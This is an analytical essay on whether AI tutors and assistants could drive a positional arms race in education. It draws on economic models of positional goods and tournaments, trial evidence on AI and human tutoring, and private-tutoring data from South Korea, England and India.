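# Whether AI Tutors and Assistants in Schooling Will Become a Positional Arms Race

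## What a positional arms race in schooling would be

A positional arms race is a contest in which each side spends more to get ahead, the spending largely cancels out, and no side can stop alone without risking falling behind. Economists have described such races in housing, interview clothes and elite education. AI tutors and assistants may start another in schooling, because the students who use them compete for university places and jobs, and the number of these does not grow when every candidate is better prepared.

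Suppose two applicants with equal grades and test scores are competing for the last place at a medical school, and each family is considering a better AI tutor at $500 for the year. If neither family buys, each applicant has a 50% chance. Suppose also that an applicant with the tutor beats one without it 80% of the time. Buying then raises a family's chance from 50% to 80% if the other family doesn't buy, and from 20% to 50% if it does. The gain is 30 percentage points either way, so any family that values the place at more than about $1,700 will buy. If both buy, each applicant's chance is 50% again, and the families have spent $1,000 between them. They would have done better to agree not to buy, but neither could be sure the other would keep the agreement.

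On those numbers, the $1,000 bought nothing. But both applicants have presumably also learned some chemistry, which one will use as a doctor and the other may use elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about AI in schooling is about how large the benefit from such learning is.

### Scarce places and positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never quite defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, at least without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Masters, seaside land and leadership jobs. Economic growth yields more cars but hardly any more leadership jobs, so access to those jobs depends on a person's rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive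 jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten study for another two years, there are still only three jobs, and probably the same three people get them. Hirsch described this as a lengthening of the obstacle course.

Most philosophers now use the term differently, following Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who define a positional good as something whose value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. Education is their main example. The two ideas are broadly compatible. The medical school place is scarce, and the test score that wins it is a positional good because its value depends on how high everyone else scores. When all candidates score higher and the number of places stays the same, the admission cutoff (the lowest score that wins a place) rises too.

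Schooling has other kinds of value as well. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, for example, helps her patients no matter how many other people have it. Levine, in *What kind of a good is education?*, discusses Sigal Ben-Porath and Michael Johanek's view that education is at once a private, a public and a positional good. Halliday (2016), in *Private education, positional goods, and the arms race problem*, similarly distinguishes education as a gatekeeper from education as preparation for adult life, and argues that markets shift the balance towards gatekeeping. Spending on education, even on a single hour of tutoring, can be both productive and positional. It is productive to the extent that it adds to what a student can do, and positional to the extent that it improves the student's chances against others without adding to what the student can do.

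### How a race wastes money

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, supplied most of the theory of positional arms races. He calls a good positional when its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive suits. Other candidates must match them or make a worse impression, and once everyone has bought an expensive suit, no one's chance of getting the job has changed.

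*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) uses two imaginary choices to explain why people race over some things and not others. Most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 6,000. But most would prefer four weeks of holiday when others have six to two weeks when others have one. Relative standing matters more in housing than in leisure, so families buy too much house and take too little time off. If it mattered equally in both, there would be no race, because families would lose as much standing in one as they gained in the other. Tutoring fits this pattern fairly well, because admissions offices compare applicants' test scores but not how much they slept. Frank also stresses that the pattern does not require envy, only that important rewards depend on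 rank.

A positional arms race can produce something of value and still be wasteful. In testimony to the US Congress, Frank (2007, *Falling Behind*) described a man who can earn $10,000 in a factory or find $11,000 worth of gold in a crowded gold field, where other prospectors would have found $9,000 of it anyway. By prospecting, he gains $1,000, but society gains only $2,000 of gold and loses $10,000 of factory work, which leaves it $8,000 worse off. Tutoring may likewise produce real learning, like the $2,000 of new gold, while families buy far more tutoring than they would if they counted the places their children take from others.

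*The Educational 'Arms Race'* (Gee, 2012) illustrates this with a hypothetical cohort of 100 students, written with Singapore in mind. Ten places at elite universities lead to jobs paying 10 units a year, and ninety other places lead to jobs paying 1. Preparing for the elite entrance exam costs 10 units, and preparing for the ordinary route costs 1. If only the ten strongest students prepare for the elite exam, the cohort spends 190 units. If twenty do, it spends 280, and if all hundred do, it spends 1,000. Total earnings are 190 units a year in every case. The model assumes, rather than shows, that preparation adds nothing to later earnings, so it shows only how fast the losers' costs mount if that assumption is true.

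The Washington Monthly applies the work of Frank and his co-author Philip Cook to elite admissions. It describes a race that harms the people in it, who still "will not unilaterally exit". Frank and Cook's remedy is an agreement that binds everyone, like steroid testing in sport.

### Tutors and assistants

An AI tutor is an AI system set up to teach through questions, hints and feedback, so that the student can later do the work alone. An AI assistant is a general AI system that can do the student's work as well as explain it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school math students a tutor, an assistant or neither. During practice, students with the assistant, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT, earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor earned grades 127% higher.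 On a later exam without AI, the assistant group did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI. The tutor group scored about the same as those students, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

So that tutor, built on the older model GPT-4, avoided the harm but did not visibly raise exam scores. Newer evidence is more favourable. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor raised unaided scores on questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, by about 6 percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos. Expert human tutors raised scores by about as much. The researchers think the result may carry over to the MCAT, the American medical school admissions test, but they did not test this.

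How AI tutors and assistants affect a positional race depends on how schools assess students. When grades come from essays written at home, an assistant can raise students' grades without improving their skill. If every student uses one, all the grades rise but no one learns more. An assistant can't help during a supervised exam, and having relied on one earlier may leave students less prepared. A tutor helps students prepare for the exam, and even if every student has one and their ranking stays the same, they all know more than they would have without it.

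In practice the same product often serves both purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a setting in ChatGPT that guides students step by step, on the free plan as well as paid ones. Students can switch it off mid-conversation, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) pointed out. Even with the setting on, Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* describes ChatGPT offering a thesis statement with blanks to fill in and, later, a rewritten opening paragraph that a student could copy. Students seem to divide almost evenly in how they use AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used it to support their own reasoning and 46% as a shortcut to answers.

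Not everything a tutor teaches is worth knowing. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts compare the AI tutors' lesson plans, one of the criteria was test-taking strategy. Better guessing and pacing will raise a student's score, but they won't help the student treat patients.

### The earlier argument over study drugs

Philosophers debated a similar worry in the 2000s, that students would take drugs such as Ritalin and modafinil to concentrate better. Critics called this cheating. Roache (2008), in *Enhancement and Cheating*, replied that education does more than let students compete. It also helps them understand the world and enrich themselves, and a ban would sacrifice any help the drugs gave with that. She added that the competition was never equal, since some students are naturally quicker, some drink coffee, and some have personal tutors, which schools do not forbid. Anyone who wants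 a ban should therefore explain how the drugs differ from a tutor.

Roache grants Hirsch's point that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better", and she would discourage a drug whose only value lay in beating other candidates. But she argues that the case for a ban is clear only if education is good for nothing except competing for qualifications. Qualifications would then be purely positional too, and the same argument would justify banning them along with the drugs.

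This works against the claim that anything that helps a student compete is cheating, but it is weaker against Frank's argument. His prospector finds $2,000 of new gold, so prospecting is not purely positional, but it is still a bad use of the man's year. An AI tutor could likewise teach something valuable and still attract far too much money and time. Roache accepts that a decision on a ban would have to weigh fairer competition against education's other benefits. For AI tutors, that weighing is the main task, and it requires figures for how much students learn and what the learning costs.

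### Five conditions

For AI to set off a positional arms race that richer families tend to win, five things would have to be true:

1. Good places are few and go by rank.
2. AI raises a student's rank.
3. Better AI, or better use of it, costs money, time or know-how that some families have more of.
4. Families respond to one another.
5. The spending adds less skill than it costs.

A positional arms race requires that rewards depend on how people compare with one another. This condition fails wherever everyone who reaches a fixed standard passes, as with a driving test. For jobs, it holds almost by definition. *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services* (Frank, 1996) compares a "good job" to a fast runner, since both are good by comparison with others.

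The second condition has to hold for the assessment that decides who gets the place. An assistant that improves homework does not help a candidate get into a university that looks only at a supervised exam.

Money may be the weakest part of the third. In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, the cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session to run and matched the human tutors, while the most expensive cost $21.24 and produced a smaller average gain than at least one cheaper tutor. Skill in using AI may matter more than money. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that fluency with AI mattered more to participants' performance than grades or prior knowledge. That would favour richer families only if this fluency rises with family income, which is a separate question.

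On the fourth, the obvious precedent is private tutoring (paid academic lessons outside school), and South Korea is the best-known case. Gee expects that once every child has a tutor, parents will compete for the best ones, who can then pick the ablest pupils. That competition looks harder to repeat with AI, since a good human tutor has only so many hours and a company can run the same model for a million students at once. Paid upgrades could still keep a race going. Frank's 1996 paper compares free public schooling, which parents must give up entirely to go private, with vouchers that they can top up. Small top-ups are cheap, so many families buy them, the extras become normal and the basic version starts to look inadequate. A free AI tutor with a paid tier is like the voucher, because families can pay a little more for a better version.

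The fifth condition has to count the student's time as well as money, because a 7-cent session still takes an hour. If AI makes tutoring nearly free, families could compete through the evenings and weekends their children spend studying instead of through fees, and household budgets would not show it.

### Waste and inequality

A positional arms race can waste money and make competition unfair, and either harm can occur without the other. Suppose two medical school applicants from equally rich families buy identical tutors that teach only exam tricks. Neither has an unfair advantage, but the money is wasted. If instead only one family can afford a tutor, and it turns an average candidate into an excellent doctor, the spending is productive but the competition is unfair. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, defends some inequality of this second kind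 because it can help the poor. Freiman argues that rich parents will favour their own children whatever the rules, and that uncapped spending on education directs this favouritism into something that also benefits poorer children. The argument depends on the spending being productive, so it doesn't justify spending on exam tricks.

Reducing one of the two harms can even worsen the other. A family too poor to match a rival's spending loses the place but adds nothing to the waste. If the family gains the means to compete, the contest becomes fairer and possibly more expensive.

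Remedies can also reduce either unfair advantage or wasted effort without reducing the other. A free tutor for every applicant could remove the rich family's advantage but leave all the applicants studying late just to keep their places. A cap on tutoring might reduce the studying but leave the advantage. Brighouse and Swift held that levelling down a positional good benefits, in some respect, those who have least of it. Tyssedal disagrees. In his example of ten candidates for three jobs, if the gaps in their education shrink but their order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. He concludes that nothing has changed. He is right about who gets the jobs, but all ten candidates would have kept the money and the evenings that the extra education would have taken.

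## How competition for a fixed number of places can cancel the gains from cheaper tutoring

If AI halves the cost of preparing for a competitive exam, families may not save money the way they would if the price of a laptop halved. Each family can afford more preparation, but other families buy more too, and the admission cutoff goes up. Families may end up spending as much as before, or more, for the same chance of a place. Economists have modeled this kind of problem since the 1970s, and the result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

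### Rat races, signals and tournaments

Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, described workers who choose between assembly lines running at different speeds. The workers on each line share its output, and employers can't observe ability directly, only the speed each worker accepts. Able workers pick a faster line than they would like so they don't have to share with slower colleagues. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found a similar pattern in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will work very hard, which they judge partly by billable hours. Junior lawyers respond by working inefficiently long hours.

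*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when education can signal ability, even if it teaches nothing. In one example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers buy 1.5 units for 0.75 and keep 1.25. The less productive workers would keep only 0.5 if they did the same, so they buy none and earn 1. Employers can now tell the two groups apart, but if no one had bought any education, they would have paid everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups are therefore worse off, even though each worker made the best choice available under the employers' rule.

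If AI halves the cost of education for both groups, the less productive workers would find 1.5 units worth buying, so the old requirement would no longer separate them from the more productive workers. If employers raise the requirement to 3 units, it separates the groups again, and the more productive workers pay 0.75, as before. The whole saving has gone into extra education, which is the longer obstacle course Hirsch described. Spence also points out that a signal only works if it costs able people less. If an AI assistant made a good essay equally easy for everyone to produce, essays would no longer separate candidates.

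A contest for rank can still be efficient, however. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) imagine two workers competing for a prize, such as a promotion, that goes to whoever produces more through effort and luck. Each works harder until the expected gain from more effort no longer justifies it. Both reason the same way, so they work equally hard and luck determines who wins. The contest is efficient because the effort produces something the employer can sell, and the employer chooses how much more the winner gets than the loser. An employer who made that difference too large would get excessive effort and lose workers to a rival. Nobody sets the gap between getting into medical school and missing out in this way, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lead to the right amount of study.

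### Why the cutoff rises

The economist Dongwoo Kim (2026), in *The Race for Elite Destinations*, uses a contest of this kind to help explain why South Koreans have so few children. The prizes in his model are jobs in the professions, teaching, the public sector and large firms, which about 18% of Koreans aged 30 to 45 hold. He compresses the admissions, licensing exams and recruitment rounds on the way to those jobs into a single contest, in which a child's score has four parts:

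score = family endowment + productive education + positional effort + luck

Productive education raises both a child's skill and their score, while positional effort raises only the score. In Kim's notation, the score is z = a + θ log h(x) + g(e) + ε, where a is the family endowment, h(x) is the skill that productive education x builds, θ is how much skill counts towards the score, g(e) is the points that positional effort e adds, and ε is luck. There are places for a fixed share of children, q, and a child gets one if their score reaches the cutoff, v. Parents in this model don't care how other people's children do. Each family takes the cutoff as given, since no single family is large enough to move it.

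Suppose that one child in five gets a place, that every child would score 60 with average luck, and that luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The luckiest fifth score at least 8.4 points above average, so the cutoff is 68.4. If only one family buys a course that adds 10 points, its child's chance of a place rises from 20% to 56%. If every family buys the course, every child's score rises by 10 points, so the cutoff rises to 78.4 and each child's chance returns to 20%. If one family then gave up the course, its child's chance would fall to about 3%.

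Kim's proof generalises this. If all families are alike and make the same choices, only luck separates winners from losers. The gap between the cutoff and the rest of the score must therefore equal the amount of luck that exactly a share q of children exceed:

v − a − θ log h(x) − g(e) = F⁻¹(1 − q)

F is the distribution of luck. The right-hand side depends only on F and the share of places, and tutoring changes neither. So if g(e) rises by 10 points for every child, v must also rise by 10 points, and no child's chance of getting a place changes.

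Kim states the result for positional effort, but the same equation applies to productive education. If AI tutors teach every candidate more chemistry and all their scores rise equally, the cutoff rises by the same amount. The candidates know more chemistry, but nobody's chance of a place improves.

The result holds only if everyone gains the same amount. A tutor that added 15 points to weak students' scores and 5 to strong students' could change who gets in. Places must also be scarce but attainable. In Kim's model, positional effort shrinks as the share of children with places approaches zero or one, because extra points then hardly change anyone's chance of getting a place.

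Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, reach a similar result with a model in which luck plays no part in admissions. Admissions officers see only the sum of a child's ability and preparation. Parents of the ablest children pay for preparation, other parents pay nothing, and the same children go to college as would have if no one had prepared. In Kim's model, luck gives many more children some hope of getting in, so families whose children miss out may well have paid too. That seems closer to South Korea, where about 77% of the households with children in Kim's main sample buy private education in a given year.

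### Wanting a place and wanting to be ahead

Parents might also compete for tutoring because they care about rank itself. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) assumes that parents judge their child's skill against the average of the top 15% of children. In the version fitted to Korean data, parents subtract 7.8% of that average from their own child's skill, so if both are 100, the child's skill counts as 92.2. When other families buy more tutoring, the average rises and the child's skill counts for less. Parents then value an extra lesson more, and families as a whole buy too much tutoring.

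This race cancels much less of the gain from better tutoring than Dongwoo Kim's does. If AI doubled every child's skill, the child in the example would count as 184.4, so the parents would still feel the improvement. In the contest for places, a gain that everyone shares improves no one's chance of getting in. The two accounts also differ about when the racing would stop. Parents who want a place for their child can relax once there are enough places, but those who want their child to be ahead of the neighbours' child will still want that after both have got in.

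Parents may care about rank mainly because rank wins places, so the distinction between the two is less sharp than it looks. Seongeun Kim and colleagues therefore build a second version of their model, in which parents care about getting their child into college and the child's chance falls as other children become more skilled. A tax on education raises the birth rate in the first version but hardly changes it in the second.

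Some Korean evidence suggests that families spend on private education more to win places than for rank itself. After the government announced 2,000 extra medical school places in February 2024, this spending grew fastest in the nonmetropolitan regions whose residents qualify for local medical schools' quotas, according to Dongwoo Kim. Parents who cared only about rank would have had little reason to respond this way. Kim also estimates that the expected value of winning a preferred job is 12.9 times the loss that comparison with others causes at average income. This ratio is weaker evidence because he infers most of the value of those jobs from how much families spend, assuming that they spend to win them.

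### Two students and one place

A two-student version of Lazear and Rosen's tournament model shows what can happen when preparation gets cheaper. The students compete for one place, worth 100 to each of them. Effort e costs c × e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. This cost, called "spending" below, includes both the student's time and the family's money. Luck follows a normal distribution, and when the students are level, one more unit of effort adds 0.05 to the chance of winning.

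One more unit of preparation is then worth 100 × 0.05 = 5 and costs c × e, so each student prepares until the two are equal. With c = 1, each chooses e = 5 and spends 5²/2 = 12.5. If AI halves c for both, each chooses e = 10 and spends 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, twice as much as before, and the odds are still even.

If only student A gets the AI, A chooses about 8.6 units of effort and B about 4.3. B tries a little less hard than before because an extra unit of effort changes the odds less when the contest is no longer close.

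| Who has AI | Spending (A, B) | Chance of winning (A, B) | Expected value after costs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5, 12.5 | 50%, 50% | 37.5, 37.5 |
| Only A | 18.7, 9.3 | 71%, 29% | 51.9, 20.1 |
| Both | 25, 25 | 50%, 50% | 25, 25 |

Each student does better with the AI whether or not the other has it, but they are worse off when both have it than when neither does. Giving B the AI that A already has makes the contest fair and leaves B somewhat better off, but raises their combined spending from 28 to 50.

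Spending can't keep doubling as AI gets cheaper. If c fell to a quarter, each student would spend 50, the full value of an even chance at the place, and either would do better to drop out. Lazear and Rosen note that this kind of contest is stable only if luck plays a large enough part.

Effort and spending also depend on the value of the place. If that value fell from 100 to 50, effort would halve and spending would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

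### When cheaper tutoring does help

A child has only so many hours, so effort is limited. If neither student can do more than 5 units, halving c cuts spending from 12.5 to 6.25, and the families keep the whole saving.

Without that ceiling, a fall in tutoring fees could hide a much heavier burden on the student. Suppose fees and the student's time each made up half the original cost, and AI eliminates the fees. The family saves 6.25 in money. But c has halved, so the student works twice as long, and the cost of the student's time rises from 6.25 to 25.

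The doubling also depends on the form of the contest. In a Tullock contest, a student's chance of winning equals that student's share of the total effort. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last, each student spends 25 whether c is 1 or 0.5. Effort doubles from 25 units to 50, so the extra effort exactly offsets the saving. Unlike in the original example, an extra hour counts for less when everyone already does many hours. An exam with a maximum mark may well work this way, since the hundredth practice paper can't add much to a score of 98%. A steeper cost curve also makes spending rise less. If cost in the original example grew with effort to the power 2.5, the exponent Dongwoo Kim uses for positional effort in his full model, halving c would raise spending by 59%.

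The largest exception is real learning. Suppose each unit of effort also teaches the student something worth v, whether or not they win the place. Each student now works until c × e = 5 + v. The value of the learning, minus everything spent, is (v² − 25)/2c for each student.

Suppose that v, the value of the skill a student learns from each unit of effort, is 3, and that c, which sets the cost of effort, is 1. Each student then does 8 units, learns skill worth 24 and bears a cost of 32, for a net loss of 8. Halving c doubles the loss to 16. If v is 10 and c is 1, each student does 15 units and learns skill worth 150 at a cost of 112.5, for a net gain of 37.5, and halving c doubles the gain to 75. Cheaper AI, which lowers c, therefore increases whatever net loss or gain the contest already produces. Students break even at v = 5, where an extra unit of effort is worth as much for what it teaches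 as for what it adds to the chance of winning a place.

Even above that threshold, the students overdo it, like Frank's gold prospector. With v at 10 and c at 1, they would do best to agree on 10 units each, which would raise each student's gain from 37.5 to 50.

### The numbers the models need

The first unknown is what share of tutoring is productive. In Dongwoo Kim's model, 77% of Korean spending on private education is positional. He infers this mainly from how much families at different incomes spend, and it fits his finding that tutoring has little measurable return. Parents' reports are harder to interpret. They attribute about 30% of spending on general school subjects to admissions preparation, studying ahead or relieving anxiety, but 66% to supplementing or deepening school lessons, which could build skill, protect a child's rank or both. The productive share could be different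 for AI tutors than for human tutors, and it will depend on what the exam rewards.

The second factor is how much more time children could spend studying. In 2024, Koreans aged 10 to 18 studied outside school for 18.2 hours a week, about 17% more than in 2004, on top of 25.5 hours of school lessons. Study outside school ranged from 13.7 hours in low-income households to 25.9 in the richest. If the richest children can hardly study more, cheap AI would mostly let poorer children catch up in hours. If the richest still have time to study more, everyone's hours may rise.

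The effect also depends on what money still buys once AI is cheap. Suppose a richer student starts with half the costs of a poorer one, perhaps because of a good human tutor, and so wins 71% of the time. If AI brings both students' costs down to the same level, their chances become equal. If AI instead halves each student's costs, the richer student's chance rises to 81%, because both work harder and the gap in their effort widens, so luck is less likely to reverse the result. In a Tullock contest, the richer student's chance would stay at two in three, because only the ratio of their costs matters. An equal percentage cut in costs can therefore favour the rich. Whether AI provides one depends on how much a human tutor, a quiet room or a better, paid AI model still helps a student who already has a good free tutor.

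## What private tutoring markets show

Private tutoring is the closest precedent for AI tutoring, because families buy it for the same exams and university places. If extra teaching sets off a positional arms race anywhere, it should be in South Korea, where most children take private lessons and one national exam weighs heavily in university admissions.

### South Korea

The Korean government has measured participation in private education every year since 2007. The share of students taking lessons fell from 77.0% that year to 67.8% in 2016, according to Dongwoo Kim. It then rose to a record 80.0% in 2024 and fell to 75.7% in 2025. These figures include art and sports lessons. In 2019, when about three quarters of students took lessons of some kind, participation in academic subjects alone stayed near 58% through high school.

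The number of Korean students who take private lessons is no higher now than in 2007, but families pay much more for the lessons. Total spending grew by 52% over the past decade, from 18.1 trillion won to 27.5 trillion, according to The Financial News' *Ministry says "private education spending has begun to fall"* (2026). Some of that growth is inflation. Spending peaked in 2024 at 29.2 trillion won, about $20 billion. The Korea Times' *Private education spending hits all-time high despite falling number of students* reported that spending rose 7.7% that year while the number of students fell 1.5%. Children also start young. In 2024, 81.2% of preschoolers aged five or older and 87.7% of elementary school pupils took private lessons, compared with 67.3% of high school students.

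Strong students spend more on tutoring than weak ones. Kim Taek-Hyung (2026) points out in *Results of the 2024 Survey on Private Education Expenditure* that, among high school students who took private lessons in 2024, the top 10% spent an average of 665,000 won a month and the bottom 20% spent 370,000. If parents mainly wanted to help struggling children catch up, weak students would probably spend more, though part of the difference may be that strong students tend to have richer parents. In *Dynamic Competition in Parental Investment and Child's Efforts*, Hyunjae Kang (2024) finds that parents' spending drops substantially once a child has got into college, and infers that they were paying to secure a college place rather than to build skills. That inference seems a little hasty, since lessons in school subjects would end with school anyway.

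In 2025, families earning at least 8 million won a month spent an average of 662,000 won a month (about $450) on each child's private education, while families earning less than 3 million won spent 192,000, according to The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026). These averages include children who take no lessons. In the richest group 84.9% of children took some, compared with 52.8% in the poorest, so per child taking lessons, the richest group spent about twice as much as the poorest, rather than more than three times as much. But in Dongwoo Kim's sample, the poorest fifth of families with children spend a larger share of their income on private education (13%) than the richest fifth (10%).

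Poorer families also seem to move in and out of the market more than richer ones. In 2024 spending grew by 12.3% in low-income households and 0.8% in high-income ones. The next year, participation fell by 5.3 percentage points in the poorest group and 2.6 points in the richest, and total spending fell too. The education ministry and the main teachers' federation disagree about why. But both years fit the tournament model fairly well, since the contest becomes more expensive when poorer families catch up and cheaper but less fair when they drop out.

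The race takes up a lot of children's time as well. Koreans aged 10 to 18 study 18 hours a week outside school, about half of it in private academies, which teach in the afternoon and evening. They spend another 6.4 hours travelling to and from study. With school lessons, that makes a 50-hour week. An AI tutor at home could save some of the travel time, but children may not get to rest if their rivals use that time to study.

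### What the spending buys

Dongwoo Kim estimates the return to this spending from a survey of students in their last year of high school in 2004. The survey recorded each family's income and spending on private education that year, along with a teacher's rating of the student's achievement. Linked records provided the student's university entrance exam score and their job and wage in 2015.

In the raw data, students whose families spent twice as much scored about 1.4 percentile points higher on the exam. But about a third of the students attended high schools that selected by examination, and heavy spenders were more likely to have children in high-scoring schools. When Kim compared students within the same school, adjusting for income and the teacher's rating, doubling the median spending of 350,000 won a month went with a difference of 0.20 percentile points. That is too small to distinguish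 from zero, and the top of the margin of error is 0.64 points. Wages at 29 also hardly differed. Among the 574 students with recorded earnings, the top of the margin of error for a doubling of spending is a difference of less than 2%.

These students are now about 40, and the survey captured only one year of their families' spending. The teacher's rating in the last year of school already reflects whatever a student learned from earlier tutoring, so adjusting for it removes that learning from the estimate and leaves roughly the effect of spending more in the final year. Families may also spend more when a child is falling behind, which would hide a benefit. However, in regions that assigned students to high schools by lottery, spending and scores were almost unrelated even before any adjustment, which would be surprising if tutoring had a large effect.

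Other researchers find somewhat larger effects. Changhui Kang (2012), in *The Effect of Private Tutoring Expenditures on Academic Performance*, studied middle school students and estimated that 10% more spending on a subject raises the score by at most 1.24% in Korean, 1.28% in English and 0.75% in math. For a student who scores 70, that is less than one mark. A second method in the paper gives only a range for the effect, and that range includes zero. Tutoring may help these students more because they are younger. Hyunjae Kang estimates that the effects of tutoring and self-study on test scores shrink substantially with age and are minimal by the end of high school, when Dongwoo Kim's survey recorded spending.

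Ku, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Does Shadow Education Contribute to Inequality?*, measured tutoring in both 10th and 12th grade and found that it raises entrance exam scores. They relied on comparisons between subjects, which may not fully separate the effect of tutoring from ability and parental support, so they accept that their estimate may be an upper bound. They also adjusted for school type and location but did not compare students within the same school. When Dongwoo Kim compares students within regions instead of within schools, his estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.87 percentile points. The choice of comparison could explain much of the disagreement.

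Small returns are hard to reconcile with an arms race, which requires that spending raise a student's rank. If doubling spending raises that rank by a fifth of a percentile point, it is unclear why families pay for tutoring.

Small differences may matter a great deal near a cutoff. The most selective universities in Hyunjae Kang's ranking take roughly the top 1% of scores. In Kang's simulations, removing students' final year of preparation hardly changes their scores but moves a significant number of top students into a different tier of university. Parents of a student close to the line therefore have good reason to pay for even a slight gain. This does less to explain why parents of average students also buy tutoring. Some of them may overestimate its effect, since heavily tutored children do get higher scores in Kim's raw figures, even if the tutoring is not the reason. Those parents are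 wasting money, but they aren't taking places from other children. An AI tutor that raised scores more than the academies do would give families a stronger reason to compete than they have now.

### What trials of human tutoring find

Tutoring looks much more effective in randomised trials. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) combined 89 trials and found an average gain of 0.29 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile. Gains were largest in earlier grades, when the tutors were teachers or trained assistants, and when sessions took place during school at least three days a week.

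Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) ran two trials of intensive math tutoring in Chicago secondary schools, described in *Not Too Late*. Students who took part gained 0.18 to 0.40 SD, and the gains lasted into later years. An earlier paper on the program, also titled *Not too late*, put its cost at $3,500 to $4,300 per student a year.

Larger tutoring programs produce smaller gains. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found an average gain of 0.42 SD across 265 trials, but only 0.21 SD in American programs for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD in programs for 1,000 or more. The *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives gains of only 0.06 to 0.09 SD for a trial in the 2023–24 school year that assigned 17,330 students in eight American school systems to tutoring or ordinary schooling. The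 tutoring seems to have worked about as well per minute as in the Chicago trials, but students got much less of it, between 631 and 2,287 minutes a year depending on the site, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 in Chicago.

Even 0.06 SD would move an average student up by more than two percentile points, about ten times what Dongwoo Kim finds for a doubling of spending. Part of the reason is that the trials compare tutoring with little or none, while Kim compares students who have some with students who have more, and students probably learn more from the first lessons than from later ones. The students and the teaching also differ. Nearly three quarters of the estimates that Kraft and colleagues combined come from elementary school reading programs, and every program taught students one to one or in groups of no more than eight. Kim's students were about to leave school, and many would have attended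 academy classes.

### How good tutoring can cancel out

Even if every student made gains as large as those in the trials, nobody's chance of admission would improve, because the cutoff would rise to match. Suppose exam scores follow a normal distribution and a tutor raises any student's score by 0.3 SD. The table shows the percentile rank of a student who would be average if nobody had a tutor.

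| Other students with a tutor | Rank with a tutor | Rank without a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62nd | 50th |
| Half, chosen at random | 56th | 44th |
| All | 50th | 38th |

The tutor makes a difference of 12 percentile points in every row, although in the last row those points only keep the student from falling behind. Demand therefore needn't weaken as tutoring spreads. Families who pay for the 12 points would pay just as much for a tutor who got them by teaching only exam tricks.

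The trials mostly measure something close to the first row, because they tutor a small share of all students and compare them with others who carry on as usual. The Korean studies have the reverse limitation. Exam scores in percentiles can't show a gain that everyone shares, since the average percentile is always about 50. Kim's estimate measures what a family gets by spending more than similar families do, which is very little at Korean levels of spending. It doesn't measure how much Korean students as a whole learn from their academies.

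A student's first two hours of tutoring a week might be mostly productive and the tenth mostly positional. Evidence from regional curfews on late-night tutoring suggests this. de Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Private Tutoring on Higher Education Outcomes*, found that tutoring's average effect on college entry was close to zero. According to Kim's summary, the effect was positive mainly for students whose parents had less education, and it declined where spending was already high.

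### England, India and the United States

Tutoring has grown in England and Wales too, but participation has levelled off. According to the Sutton Trust's *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), the share of state secondary pupils who had ever had a private tutor rose from 18% in 2005 to 30% in 2017, and was 29% in 2025. These figures do not show whether the pupils who have tutors are having more lessons or paying more for them. The income gap is much smaller than in Korea: 30% of pupils from the best-off households have had a tutor, compared with 23% of those from the worst-off. The regional gap is wider than the income gap, with 45% of pupils in London having had a tutor, compared with 27% in the rest of England.

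Tutoring in England clusters around exams. A quarter of pupils had tutoring in Year 11, when they take the national GCSE exams, compared with 10% the year before. In India, *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (Ministry of Statistics & Programme Implementation, 2025), a government survey of 57,742 students, found 27% of them in private coaching, as Pandit (2025) reported in *27% of students rely on private coaching, urban participation higher*. Urban families spent an average of 3,988 rupees a year per student and rural families 1,793. The pattern is similar to England's. By grades 11 and 12, households spend nearly as much on coaching as on school itself, according to *Shadow Classrooms*, an analysis from CEDA, a research centre at Ashoka University. Timing alone can't prove that the spending is positional, because students might also need more help as the material gets harder, but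 GCSE material isn't enough harder than the previous year's to explain a jump from 10% to 25%.

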